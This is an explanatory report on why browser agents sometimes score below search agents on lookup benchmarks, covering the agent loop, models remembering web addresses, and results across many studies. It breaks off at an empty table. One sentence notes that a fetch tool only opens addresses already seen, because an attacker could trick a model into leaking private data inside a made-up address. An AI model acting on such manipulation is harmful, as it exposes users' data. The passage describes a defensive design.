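# Search agents and browser agents: why more tools can lower a language model's performance

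## What are search agents and browser agents?

A language model without tools can use only what it learned in training and the text it is given. It can name the capital of Peru but usually can't look up last month's inflation rate, so developers connect models to the web, mostly in one of two ways. A search agent is a language model that works in a loop with a search tool, and often with a second tool that fetches pages, but it cannot interact with those pages. A browser agent is a language model that controls a browser, so it can open addresses, click, type and scroll. It may also have a separate search tool.

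A browser agent can do nearly everything a search agent can and much more, yet it scores lower on some lookup tasks. One hypothesis is that a model that can open any address goes to pages it remembers from training instead of searching for current ones. There are several competing hypotheses, and judging between them requires knowing what each kind of agent can do at a given step and what it gets back.

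### The loop

Both kinds of agent run on the same loop of thoughts, actions and observations. *ReAct* (2022) introduced this now common form of the loop. A thought is text in which the model works out what to do next, an action is a call to a tool, and an observation is what the tool returns. The model only writes text, so a program called the scaffold reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. The scaffold also supplies the instructions, the tool set (all the actions the agent may call in a run) and the limits, such as the 30 tool calls allowed in *GISA* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking assistants.

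*RIVO* (Li, Huang and Yu, 2026) formalizes the loop. The agent starts from a question $q_0$ and keeps a history $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ of its earlier reasoning, its tool calls and their results. At turn $t$, the model reads $q_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ and produces either a final answer or an action $a_t$. The environment runs the action and returns an observation $o_t = \mathcal{E}(a_t)$, which is added to the history, and the loop repeats. The full record of reasoning, actions and observations on one task is called the trajectory.

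Each action therefore depends on the text in the input and on the model's weights. On the first turn the history is empty, so the input contains only the question, the instructions and perhaps a starting page. Anything else that influences the first action comes from training.

Scaffolds differ in how much history they keep. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave its model a fresh input at every step, with a written summary as the only record of what the model had already done. *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of past actions and the model's short conclusions from earlier steps, but shows only the current page in full. Other scaffolds keep every page the model has visited.

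### What each agent can do, and what it sees

A search agent typically has up to three actions: query, fetch and find. OpenAI's web search tool offers these three as search, open_page and find_in_page. A query returns a ranked list, usually with a title, an address and a snippet of text for each result. In *GISA*, the list is the top ten results from Google. A fetch returns the text of a page, though designs vary a lot. *GISA* has the agent's underlying model summarise each page before the agent reads it, to reduce noise. The tool in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* returns the full text by default, about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF.

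A search agent never gets the live page, so it can't fill in a form or press a button that loads more rows. Anthropic notes that its fetch tool does not support websites that JavaScript builds on the reader's machine. *Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), identifies such pages, interactive components and logins as the main weakness of retrieval through search interfaces. A browser can handle all of these, but it is slower, uses more computing power and has to deal with pages that vary and break.

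A browser agent's actions resemble those of a person at a keyboard. In BrowserGym, a standard research environment, the actions listed in the *Action space* documentation include clicking an element, filling a field, scrolling, switching tabs, going back, and `goto(url)`, which opens whatever address the model writes. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes the interaction as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent must choose each action based on its current observation, without access to the full state of the environment.

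That observation is mainly either page structure or a screenshot. Page structure is usually given as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and fields, and the model clicks on an element by giving its identifier. Yu and colleagues use this form. In the tool that Google sells for controlling computers, the application sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with something like "click at x 450, y 120", and the application carries out the click and sends a new screenshot. Google's sample code also sends the page's current address. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse*, from the documentation of a widely used browser automation tool, describes both approaches. The tool uses references to elements by default and pixel coordinates in a separate vision mode.

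A search agent searches with a single call that returns a clean list of results. An agent that has only a browser must load a search engine, type the query, read the results page with whatever else is on it, and click a result. The older Gemini 2.5 version of Google's tool has an action named "search", but it only opens the default search engine, and the model still has to type the query.

In practice the two designs are the ends of a range, and many browser agents also have a search tool. For example, *Available Tools*, the action list for the open-source browser agent Browser Use, includes both "search" and "navigate". Version 1.0 of Browser Use has since replaced fixed actions with Python code, which the model writes using helpers such as `goto_url` and `click_at_xy`. Nous Research, whose Hermes agent has both search tools and a browser, recommends search for simple retrieval, because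 it is faster and cheaper, and the browser when the agent has to interact with a page.

Many search agents can open any web address. The fetch tool in *GISA* takes a URL as its input, so a model could give it one that the model made up. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, either from the user or in earlier results. This restriction is for security, because an attacker could trick a model into sending out private data inside a made-up address. As a side effect, the model can't use the tool to open an address from memory.

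| System | Search action | Opens an address the model wrote itself | Operates pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Yes (Bing) | No | Follows links and scrolls, no forms |
| *GISA* | Yes (Google) | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, search plus fetch | Yes | No | No |
| Yu and colleagues | No separate tool | Yes, within a stored copy of Wikipedia | Yes |
| Browser Use, before version 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

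The middle column matters most for the explanation from memory, and it does not match the division into search agents and browser agents.

### Why a model can remember an address

Parametric memory is the information stored in a model's trained weights, which it can use without looking anything up. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) separates the information in a model's parameters from the information in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input. For an agent, this is roughly the difference between information from training and information gathered during the task.

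Training on an enormous amount of text adjusts a language model's weights to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. Strings that recur become easy for it to reproduce. Web addresses recur often in citations, link lists, forum posts and software documentation, and they follow regular patterns. A model trained on the addresses of the 2016, 2017 and 2018 editions of a report can produce a plausible address for the 2019 edition even if it never saw one, and the result looks the same as an address it memorized.

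*Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines* (2023) put this to use. Its method, LLM-URL, has a model write the addresses of Wikipedia pages that should answer a question, then retrieves those pages and passes them to a second step that reads out the answer. The paper reports that this can find more accurate documents than existing retrieval methods. Some of the addresses were malformed or pointed to Wikipedia pages that do not exist, and the researchers removed these before scoring. A browser agent has no such filter, so it lands on the error page. Wikipedia addresses are also among the easiest to recall because they are little more than article titles, while the address of a PDF deep inside a ministry's website is much harder.

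A model's weights can hold far more addresses than that if it is trained to memorize them. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) fine-tunes language models to go straight from a query to one of about 200 million web addresses. Each address is represented by a pair of new tokens, each with 65,536 possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion pairs. For example, the New York Times page for the puzzle game Connections is the pair (1424, 56829). This is only weak evidence of how many addresses an ordinary model learns by accident, because these models were trained deliberately and learned compact codes rather than the full addresses a browser needs.

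A model's knowledge dates from its training, and its weights don't change when sites are redesigned or departments merge. In this report, direct navigation means opening an address that the agent produced itself and that no search result or page had shown it.

### One lookup, two routes

In an invented example, a model is asked how many kilometres of rural road a transport ministry resurfaced in 2019. The ministry's annual report for that year gives the answer as 1,840. When the model was trained, the report was at a simple address on the ministry's website. The government has since merged that website into a national portal, and the old address no longer works.

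The search agent starts with a query containing the ministry's name, "annual report 2019" and "rural roads resurfaced". Of the ten results, the first is a newspaper article whose snippet includes "nearly 2,000 kilometres". The third is the report at its new address on the portal, and the sixth is its old address, which the search engine has not yet removed. The model fetches the third result, searches the long text for "resurfaced", finds the table and answers 1,840.

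The search could have gone wrong if the model had used the newspaper's round number, or if fetching the sixth result had returned an error (`url_not_accessible` in Anthropic's tool). After such an error, though, the other nine results are still in the history, and the model can try again with one more call.

The browser agent begins at an empty tab. It might load a search engine, type the same query and click the third result, which is the search agent's route with a few extra steps. Or it might skip the search and, as its first action, enter the ministry's old web address from memory.

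When an agent follows an old link to a government statistic, the best outcome is a plain error, which is at least unambiguous. The link may instead redirect to the government portal's home page, where the agent finds a menu of forty departments and no hint of which one to click. In the worst case, the old page still loads and shows a provisional figure, say 1,610, that the ministry later corrected, with nothing on the screen to mark it as wrong.

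After the error or the redirect, the agent can still turn to a search engine, after losing a step or two. It can also try variants of the dead address or work through the portal's menus page by page, which uses up its allowed steps and fills its input with text unrelated to roads. Unlike a list of search results, a failed address doesn't give the agent other pages to try.

If the ministry had not changed its website, the same first action would have been the best one, because it would have led straight to the report without going through a potentially misleading newspaper article. Direct navigation depends on the address still being valid, so it often works on stable sites.

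The search agent in *GISA* could also have skipped the search by guessing an address and opening it with its fetch tool. The agent that Nakano and colleagues built could browse, but it could not skip the search this way because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. An agent needs to be able to open an arbitrary address to do this. Going from a search agent to a browser agent usually changes other things too, including the form in which pages arrive, the number of steps a search takes and the number of available actions. If the browser agent scores lower, we cannot tell from the score which of these changes caused it.

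### From WebGPT to deep research

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using a text-only browser. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A year later, *ReAct* got models to interleave reasoning and tool use by giving them a few worked examples in the prompt. Commercial products for long, multi-step research followed. According to Huang and colleagues, Google released Gemini Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI released its own Deep Research in February 2025 and ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The companies have mostly not disclosed how their products browse, but Huang and colleagues infer from the capabilities of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's research products that they run browsers in the background. By late 2026, multi-step research no longer needed a dedicated model, and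 OpenAI was recommending its general model GPT-6.2 Astra for it, with web search on and reasoning effort set high.

Comparisons of these systems very often use two benchmarks, GAIA and BrowseComp. GAIA, from 2023, has 466 questions for general assistants. The answers are short and checkable, but finding them often takes web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check.

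## Do browser agents score lower than search agents?

Sometimes they do. When researchers gave the same model both kinds of tools, the browser agent scored far lower on some lookup tests, about the same on others and higher on a few.

We can't tell from the GAIA and BrowseComp leaderboards whether browsers lower scores, because the entries usually differ in both model and tools. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025) lists BrowseComp scores of 49.7% for OpenAI's o3 with a browser and 5.2% for ASearcher-Web-32B, an open model with tools for searching and visiting pages. These models are so different that the gap is almost no evidence about the effect of browsers. The comparisons below are more useful because most of them keep the model the same.

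### One model, two sets of tools

The largest loss for a browser agent is on *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of 302 long research tasks by the VeriGUI Team. In one task, the agent must identify the Chinese bank listed in Hong Kong that rose most in a ranking by net interest margin between 2022 and 2023. It must also give the bank's margin before and after, stock code, asset growth and chairman. People recording the reference solutions needed about 270 mouse and keyboard actions per task, and a session usually took one to two hours.

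The benchmark has two main scores. The success rate is the share of tasks an agent completes in full, and the completion rate estimates how much of each answer it gets right. The team ran two models both as search agents, which received text from an open-source search tool, and as browser agents, which ran in Browser Use.

| Model and design | Success rate | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, search | 9.9% | 32.5% |
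| GPT-5, Browser Use | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| o3, search | 6.0% | 26.1% |
| o3, Browser Use | 6.6% | 26.7% |

GPT-5 solved 30 tasks with search and 9 with the browser, while o3 solved 18 with search and 20 with the browser. GPT-5's drop is too large to be chance, and any explanation of it must also explain why o3's score didn't fall. If long pages or a larger choice of actions were enough to lower scores, o3's score should have fallen too.

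GPT-5 also scored well below older models in the same browser scaffold. GPT-4.1 had a completion rate of 21.4%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 25.0%. Claude 4.0 Sonnet, at 12.2%, did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet too. These low scores look more like a bad fit between certain models and Browser Use than a general effect of browsing.

GPT-5 also did badly in OWL, a multi-agent system that combines search tools, a browser and page scrapers. Its completion rate was 15.4%, compared with 27.2% for o3. OWL's instructions prohibited inventing or guessing web addresses. If GPT-5 followed them, remembered addresses can't explain its low score. *VeriWeb* does not report whether it did, and OWL differs from Browser Use in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

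The team also had GPT-5, acting as a judge, label what was wrong with each answer. One answer could receive several labels.

| Label | GPT-5, search | GPT-5, Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 172 | 81 |
| Incomplete result | 158 | 254 |
| Retrieval failure | 23 | 94 |
| Irrelevant result | 16 | 28 |

The most common problem was a wrong detail with search (46% of all labels) and a missing detail with the browser (55%). The judge marked 254 of the 302 browser answers as incomplete. In the paper's interpretation, browser agents are better at locating relevant sources but struggle to collect everything the task requires. That doesn't fit GPT-5 well, since its retrieval failures rose fourfold with the browser. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 found less with the browser and so reported less, which would also explain why it made fewer false statements. For o3, both scores and retrieval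 failures barely changed (16 failures with search and 20 with the browser).

The paper suggests that more tools make decisions harder, and that this "additional decision-making overhead may even hinder planning", but it does not test this possibility. The failure labels can't test it either, because the judge saw only the task, the reference answer and the agent's answer, not the trajectory. An agent that opened dead addresses, one that got lost in a long page and one that ran out of steps could all get the same label.

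On the first subtask of each task, which usually asks for a broad list, GPT-5 succeeded 23.2% of the time with search and 12.9% with the browser. When GPT-5 was given the correct result of that subtask and asked to complete the remaining steps, each of which depends on the one before, it succeeded 15.6% of the time with search and 4.6% with the browser. The browser agent was therefore behind even when it didn't have to build the initial list, and the relative gap was larger on the remaining steps.

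Most of these models are now out of date, but a comparison from October 2026 gave a similar result. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent designs on GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest model in any of the comparisons here, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The 100 tasks came from WideSearch, which asks an agent to fill in a table from many sources. The score counts individual table items and falls for missing or wrong items. The four designs built around search averaged 65.8%, and all three browser designs, including Browser Use, scored below that average.

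The browser designs did better, however, on 100 tasks from WebArena-Verified, where an agent has to operate a website (to reorder a product, for example). They averaged 54.7%, and every search design scored lower, even though the researchers had given the search designs browser actions for this test. The search designs still saw pages as clean text, which often leaves out the details an agent needs to use a button or a form.

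Kim and colleagues say browser agents score lower on WideSearch partly because browsers return long, noisy output, which uses up context when an agent has to read many sources. But these agents also had no separate search tool and had to search by operating web pages, so their lower scores could come from lacking a search tool rather than from having a browser.

### Adding a browser to a search tool

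A lower score is harder to explain when a model keeps its search tool and gains a browser, because it could ignore the browser and do at least as well as before. Kim and colleagues built such an agent, with a search tool, clean page text and a full browser. It scored 66.0% on WideSearch, almost exactly the average of the search designs, and 74.0% on WebArena-Verified, well above the browser designs.

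In this test, the browser did not lower the lookup score, but it raised the average input per model call on WideSearch from about 47,000 tokens to 182,000. One reason was that the agent often opened the same page in both forms, either because one was missing something or to check one against the other.

A larger experiment in the same paper found a small loss. It ran three agents on GPT-5.6-Luna. Fetch-then-Explore is a search agent that saves page text to files and then searches the files. CLI-Anything Browser reads and operates pages through text commands. The combined agent has search, files and a browser.

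| Benchmark | Fetch-then-Explore | Search, files and browser | CLI-Anything Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch (filling in tables) | 74.5% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| SealQA (conflicting search results) | 66.5% | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| WebWalkerQA (answers within one website) | 63.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% |

The combined agent scored 0.7 to 4.6 points lower than the search agent on all three. The gap was widest on WebWalkerQA, which is surprising because that benchmark starts the agent at a given address and makes it work through the site from there, and a browser should help with that. On WebArena-Verified, however, the combined agent scored 57.8% and the search agent 26.4%.

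This is the closest available test of whether adding a browser hurts a recent model, and it suggests a much smaller loss than GPT-5's. The test is imperfect because the two agents differ in their code as well as their tools. Kim and colleagues built the combined agent, while Fetch-then-Explore is another group's published system.

*Efficient Agents* (2025), by a team at the electronics company OPPO, comes closer to changing one thing at a time. The team started with a standard agent running GPT-4.1, varied individual components, and tested each version on the 165 development questions of GAIA. They tried three tools for web pages while keeping the search sources the same.

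| Page tool | Correct | Correct, hardest level | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler that fetches static elements | 53.3% | 30.8% | 243,000 |
| Browser with basic processing | 58.2% | 30.8% | 327,000 |
| Browser with advanced operations, such as page-up and page-down | 49.1% | 19.2% | 199,000 |

The basic browser scored higher than the crawler, so using a browser was not a problem in itself. The advanced operations seemed to hurt, as the browser with them scored nine points lower than the basic one. The crawler and the advanced browser differed by only seven questions overall, and by three out of 26 on the hardest level, so those differences could easily be chance.

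The advanced browser used the fewest tokens, so too much page text is unlikely to explain its low score. The model may have read one screen at a time and given up before it reached the relevant part, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't analyse the trajectories. The paper also describes the simpler tools as more efficient, but in its own figures the advanced browser cost less per correct answer ($0.88) than the crawler ($1.32).

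Search affected accuracy about as much as the page tool did in these tests. With the crawler, going from two search sources to five raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4%. Cutting rewritten queries from ten to three lowered accuracy to 49.1%, the same score as the advanced browser.

The strongest evidence for adding a browser comes from *EigentSearch-Q+* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on four benchmarks with about 2,600 questions in total. It tested each model with no tools, with Google search alone, and as the browser agent of Eigent, an open-source system for computer use. The browser agent had the same Google search, plus a browser, a command line and a way to take notes. A further version added planning tools.

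With GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, the browser agent consistently beat search alone, and search alone beat having no tools. MiniMax M2.5 was the exception, as search alone matched or beat the browser agent on two benchmarks, SimpleQA-Verified (1,000 short factual questions) and FRAMES (824 questions that combine facts from several sources).

Zhang and colleagues suggest that MiniMax M2.5 is strong enough to make up for some of the missing tools. The cause could also be the models' different settings, since MiniMax M2.5 reasoned before acting while the researchers had switched reasoning off for GPT-5.1.

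A bigger problem with reading this as a win for browsers is that the search agent was very weak. Its only tool was Google search, so it could see results but not open them, while the browser agent could read whole pages. A search agent with a fetch tool can do this too, and might have closed much of the gap. The search agent's inability to open pages would also help explain the exception, because the answer to a short factual question is often already in the snippet.

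### Commercial products and specially trained agents

*BearCubs* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial agents on 111 questions about the live web. Of these, 56 need only text, and the other 55 need something else, such as watching a video, playing a web game or moving through a 3D tour. People who had not seen the questions got 84.7% right.

| Agent | All questions | Text questions |
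|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator (browser) | 23.4% | 33.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (no computer use) | 36.0% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI ChatGPT Agent (browser) | 65.8% | 76.8% |

Operator scored well below Deep Research. On the text questions, Deep Research got 34 right and Operator got 19. These questions are the fairer test because Song and colleagues removed questions from the other half of the set if a text-based agent such as Deep Research could answer them.

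Many of Operator's failures were questions it didn't answer. It left 29 of the 111 questions unanswered, while Deep Research left one. Song and colleagues found that Operator spent over 14 minutes on average before getting trapped in a loop. On another question, which named a particular encyclopedia, Operator found a copy but immediately left the page and took a wrong answer from a different website. Deep Research's score somewhat overstates its performance, though, since more than a third of its correct answers relied on secondary sources or on no source.

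Less than five months after the Operator tests, ChatGPT Agent, also a browser agent, beat both. It was ahead even on the text questions, where a browser should matter least. These products use different models and training, so their scores are poor evidence of whether a browser helps or hurts. But together the results show that controlling a browser doesn't inevitably lead to low scores.

Training can also reverse the usual order, so that a small model scores higher as a browser agent than as a search agent. Yu and colleagues compared their BrowserAgent, from the last section, with Search-R1, a search agent that other researchers had trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They report that BrowserAgent matched the reference answer exactly 40.7% of the time on average across six question-answering benchmarks, against 34.8% for Search-R1. Its advantage was mainly on questions that combine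 several facts. On Natural Questions, which contains mostly simple factual questions, Search-R1 scored slightly higher, with 39.3% against 38.8%.

Before this training, the base model scored 12.4% in the same browser, lower than the 14.3% it scored with no retrieval. Formatting explains part of the low score, since exact matching rejects correct answers in the wrong form, and a panel of model judges accepted 16.0% of the same answers. Even so, without this training, the 7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the browser.

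The two agents also learned differently. BrowserAgent trained on 5,300 successful examples that GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, had produced in that browser, and then on a selection of its own correct answers. Search-R1 learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. It's therefore hard to say how much of the difference in their scores comes from the browser and how much from copying a stronger model.

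BrowserAgent's lead also depended on its scaffold, which allowed up to 30 steps. When Yu and colleagues cut the limit to 6, the average score fell to 34.3%, just below Search-R1. The higher limit raised the average number of steps only from 3.6 to 4.3, so most of the benefit probably came from a minority of questions that needed more steps. Removing the agent's notes from earlier steps also lowered the score, from 39.2% to 34.8%, in a version with only the first stage of training.

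BrowserAgent also worked in an easy setting, because each run started on a stored copy of Wikipedia with a search box on the page. In both example trajectories that the paper prints in full, the model began by typing into that box. A stored copy has no redesigned sites or moved pages, so this comparison can't show much about the harm from outdated addresses.

### Unequal test conditions

Four of these six studies hold the model fixed. The table below also lists whether the browser agent had its own search tool.

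| Comparison | Same model? | Browser agent has a search tool? | Higher score on lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriWeb* | Yes | Yes, built into Browser Use | Search with GPT-5, about equal with o3 |
| Kim and colleagues, browser alone | Yes | No | Search |
| Kim and colleagues, browser added | Yes | Yes | Equal, or search by a few points |
| *Efficient Agents* | Yes | Yes | Basic browser, then crawler, then advanced browser |
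| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Browser with GPT models, mixed with MiniMax M2.5 |
| Song and colleagues | No | Not disclosed | Deep Research over Operator, ChatGPT Agent over both |
| Yu and colleagues | Same base, different training | No, but a search box on the first page | Browser |

A search tool doesn't guarantee a good result, because GPT-5 had one in Browser Use and still did badly. But in the comparison where none of the browser agents had a search tool, they all scored lower than the search agents, and most of the gap disappeared once the researchers gave them one.

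The form of the input differs too. In *VeriWeb*, the search agents received only text while the browser agents handled text and images, and Operator worked from the pixels on the screen. Images can't fully explain the low scores, because the browser agents that Kim and colleagues tested on WideSearch read pages as text outlines and still scored lower than search agents. BrowserAgent, which read pages in the same form, scored higher than search agents.

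*VeriWeb* also gave the two kinds of agent different prompts. The search agents got a few lines of general guidance, including a request for concise answers, while the browser agents got the official Browser Use prompt. A prompt tuned on one generation of models may work poorly with the next. This could be part of why GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet did worse than older models, though nobody has tested this by running them with a different prompt.

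Technical failures are more likely to hurt browser agents because their runs last longer. On *VeriWeb*, a browser agent took about 10 minutes per task and a search agent took about 4. *VeriWeb* found that some browser runs had returned nothing, mostly because of unstable connections to the models or tools, and reran those tasks before publishing the current scores. This fixes the most obvious failures but would miss runs where a connection failed halfway and the agent submitted a partial answer. It would be useful to know how often that happened, since GPT-5's main problem in the browser was incomplete answers.

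The VeriGUI Team also ran each experiment only once, because of the cost. It had two model judges each score the deep research agents' answers eight times. For each judge, the standard deviation of an agent's completion rate was below one percentage point. The two judges differed by about five points on o4-mini, but they ranked the four agents in the same order. This suggests the judging is fairly stable, but it doesn't show how much an agent's answers would change on a second attempt. GPT-5's gap is large enough that it would probably appear again in a repeat, while o3's difference of two tasks could disappear or reverse.

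Limits on time and steps affect the designs differently. Song and colleagues stopped most browser agents after 15 minutes but gave ChatGPT Agent 45 minutes, because it sometimes needed more than 15 to find the right answer. More time probably would not have helped Operator, since its correct answers took about three minutes on average and its longest runs tended to end in loops.

A limit on steps is harder to make fair. An agent with only a browser needs several steps for each search, so if both agents get six steps, the browser agent can make fewer searches. Developers of browser agents have started to remove this disadvantage. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces but can also call a search service directly, which replaces many repetitive page actions.

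## How can an extra tool hurt a model that is free to ignore it?

An extra tool can hurt a model only if the model sometimes chooses the wrong tool. A perfect chooser with both search and a browser would use the browser only where it was better, so it would never score lower than with search alone. In symbols, let $p_a(x)$ be the chance of solving task $x$ with tool $a$. A perfect chooser with the tool set $A$ scores the average over all tasks of $\max_{a \in A} p_a(x)$, and adding a tool to $A$ can't lower that maximum. But GPT-5 did much worse in a browser than with search on *VeriWeb*.

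An extra tool can hurt a language model because the model doesn't always know which tool suits a task and may choose the wrong one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next action. The probabilities add up to one, so any probability given to a new tool is taken from the other actions. Ideally, this shift would happen only on tasks that suit the new tool, but how well the model limits it to those tasks depends on its training. A model that rarely used a browser in training, or used one mostly for shopping and forms, may use one poorly to look up a statistic.

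### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent faces 100 lookup tasks. Search would solve 60 of them, and direct navigation (opening an address from memory) would solve 35. With search alone, the agent scores 60%. It then gets a browser and navigates directly on 40% of tasks, regardless of which tasks suit that method. Its expected score is

$$0.6 \times 0.60 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.50.$$

Adding direct navigation lowered the agent's score by ten points. If direct navigation solves 10 tasks that search can't, an agent that always chose the right tool would solve 70, ten more than with search alone.

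An agent can also gain without choosing perfectly. Let $q$ be the share of tasks on which it uses the new tool, $n$ the new tool's success rate on those tasks, and $s$ the success rate the old tool would have had on them. The new tool then changes the score by $q(n - s)$, which in the example is $0.4 \times (0.35 - 0.60) = -0.10$. An agent that navigates directly only to sites with stable addresses could have $n$ above $s$ and so score higher, even though direct navigation is worse on average.

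The example also treats the first choice as final. Direct navigation fails on 26 of the 40 tasks where the agent tries it. If the agent noticed every failure and switched to search, and search solved 60% of those tasks too, it would recover about 16 of them and score about 66%, better than search alone. To match search alone, it would need to notice and switch after about 64% of the failures. These estimates are optimistic, because tasks where one method fails are probably harder than average for the other, and the failed attempt uses up steps. Still, a poor first choice does much less damage if the agent notices the failure and has enough steps left to try something else.

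An extra tool can hurt a real agent in at least four ways. The agent may call a tool that doesn't suit the step. Tool descriptions and outputs may fill the context with text the agent doesn't need. The format for calling tools may disrupt its reasoning. Finally, calls to the new tool may replace some calls to an old one that was working, even when each new call looks sensible.

### Choosing the wrong tool

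*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether specialised tools improve on web search. Its 621 questions cover medicine and biology, finance, maps, video, the general web, and combinations of these. Its 77 tools include mapping services, financial data feeds and biomedical databases. The team revised each question until an agent with only web search failed to answer it, so the specialised tools should have had a large advantage. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

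| Questions | Number of specialised tools | Web search only | Specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 20 | 32.6% | 40.0% |
| Medicine and biology | 15 | 53.1% | 43.4% |
| Video | 11 | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| General web | 2 | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Finance | 29 | 41.0% | 30.0% |
| Several domains | All 77 | 41.7% | 39.8% |
| Overall | | 38.2% | 38.6% |

GPT-5's gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and GLM-4.5, the other model compared, rose from 20.6% to 21.5%. But most of these rows don't show the effect of adding tools, because the specialised tools replaced web search on questions about a single domain. GPT-5 may have done worse in finance only because it no longer had web search.

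The agents had access to every tool only on the questions that span several domains. On those questions, GPT-5's correct answers fell from 43 to 41 out of 103, and GLM-4.5's fell from 15 to 13. Either drop could easily be due to chance. More surprisingly, the agents gained nothing from dozens of relevant tools on questions designed to need them.

Extra tools can hurt partly because models choose among them poorly. Du and colleagues sorted the tool calls by result and found that agents picked the wrong tool markedly more often in finance and on the multi-domain questions, where they had the most tools. Badly formed calls were more common where the tools took many parameters. Most calls returned nothing useful for the question, even when they ran correctly. The paper attributes 22.4% of failures to choosing the wrong tool or using a tool incorrectly.

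A large library can also lead to bad choices before the model sees any tools. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave three models libraries of 100, 250 and 500 small scientific functions, such as unit converters and gas-law calculators. A separate program gave the model the three functions whose descriptions best matched the problem or its current step.

Going from 100 to 500 functions lowered accuracy in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, subject and retrieval method. The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B on materials science, which fell from 35.8% to 24.0%, below the 30.1% it scored with no tools. But GPT-3.5-turbo improved from 60.0% to 64.2% on physics with one of the retrieval methods, and 23 of the 24 combinations still scored higher with 500 functions than with no tools.

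The paper calls this the "Tool Overload Phenomenon" and offers two explanations. Similar functions may crowd the right one out of the retrieved set, and the model may struggle to tell near-duplicates apart. The experiment does not separate these two effects. But the program retrieved the same number of functions at a time as the library grew, so the drop must come from which functions it retrieved. A browser agent usually sees its whole list of actions, so retrieval can't be what lowers its score. The models tested were also old by 2026. The newest were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024.

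Web agents provide a better test, because researchers can add tools without taking anything away. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started with agents that click and type on the websites in WebArena, a benchmark that simulates a shop, a forum and three other sites. It then added three sets of tools, in which each tool replaces a series of clicks. People wrote the first set, which averaged 437 interfaces per website. GPT-5-mini wrote the second, with about 8 tools per website, and GPT-4o wrote the third, with about 88. The table shows how each set changed the success rate, in percentage points.

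| Model using the tools | 437 tools by people | 8 tools by GPT-5-mini | 88 tools by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | +12.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +16.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +14.6 | +4.9 | −0.7 |

The largest set of tools helped by far the most, so the number of tools can't be the main problem. The tools written by models mostly helped models weaker than the model that wrote them. GPT-5 scored slightly lower with both sets, and did so again on a second benchmark that relies more on images. Any one of these four losses, which ranged from 0.9 to 3.5 points, could be chance, but it would be a slightly odd coincidence for all of them to go the same way.

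Lou and colleagues then varied which model wrote the tools. On the forum, GPT-5 completed 47.4% of tasks by clicking and typing alone. It completed 37.7% with tools written by GPT-4o and 48.2% with tools it had written itself. The team chose this site because the effect had been clearest there, so a ten-point loss is probably not typical. Much as in the example above, GPT-5 was free to ignore GPT-4o's tools and do the task its own way, but it used them often enough to do worse.

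The paper attributes the drop in performance to tools that do too much. Many of GPT-4o's tools carried out a long, specific series of clicks that worked only if the page was in the right state. The agents never called a large share of these tools. The calls they did make sometimes failed, and the agent then had to correct the call or undo the damage. A model can't easily predict these failures because the description it reads covers what the tool is meant to do, but not how often it works.

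### Filling the context

A tool can take up space in the model's input even if the model never calls it, because the scaffold usually includes a description of every tool. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 99% Success Paradox* that these descriptions can use many thousands of tokens before the task begins. One remedy is a selector that shows the model only the tools likely to be relevant.

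Repantis and colleagues show that such a selector can score well on how often it includes a relevant tool, even if it chooses no better than chance. Suppose 10 tools out of 100 are relevant to a task and the selector shows the model 30. A random choice of 30 would include at least one relevant tool about 98% of the time, but the model would still have to sort through 30 mostly irrelevant tools.

The paper has weaker evidence that the extra tools harm the model's answers. This evidence comes from a sorting task that used retrieved documents instead of tools, with 50 questions per setting. Accuracy could fall substantially when the model received 100 documents instead of 10.

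*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of surplus tools directly. Models answered questions about data tables using only simple tools, such as one that filters rows and one that averages a column. The team ran each model once with all 100 tools and once with only the tools used in a known correct solution.

| Model | Easy, needed tools only | Easy, all 100 tools | Hard, needed tools only | Hard, all 100 tools |
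|---|---|---|---|---|
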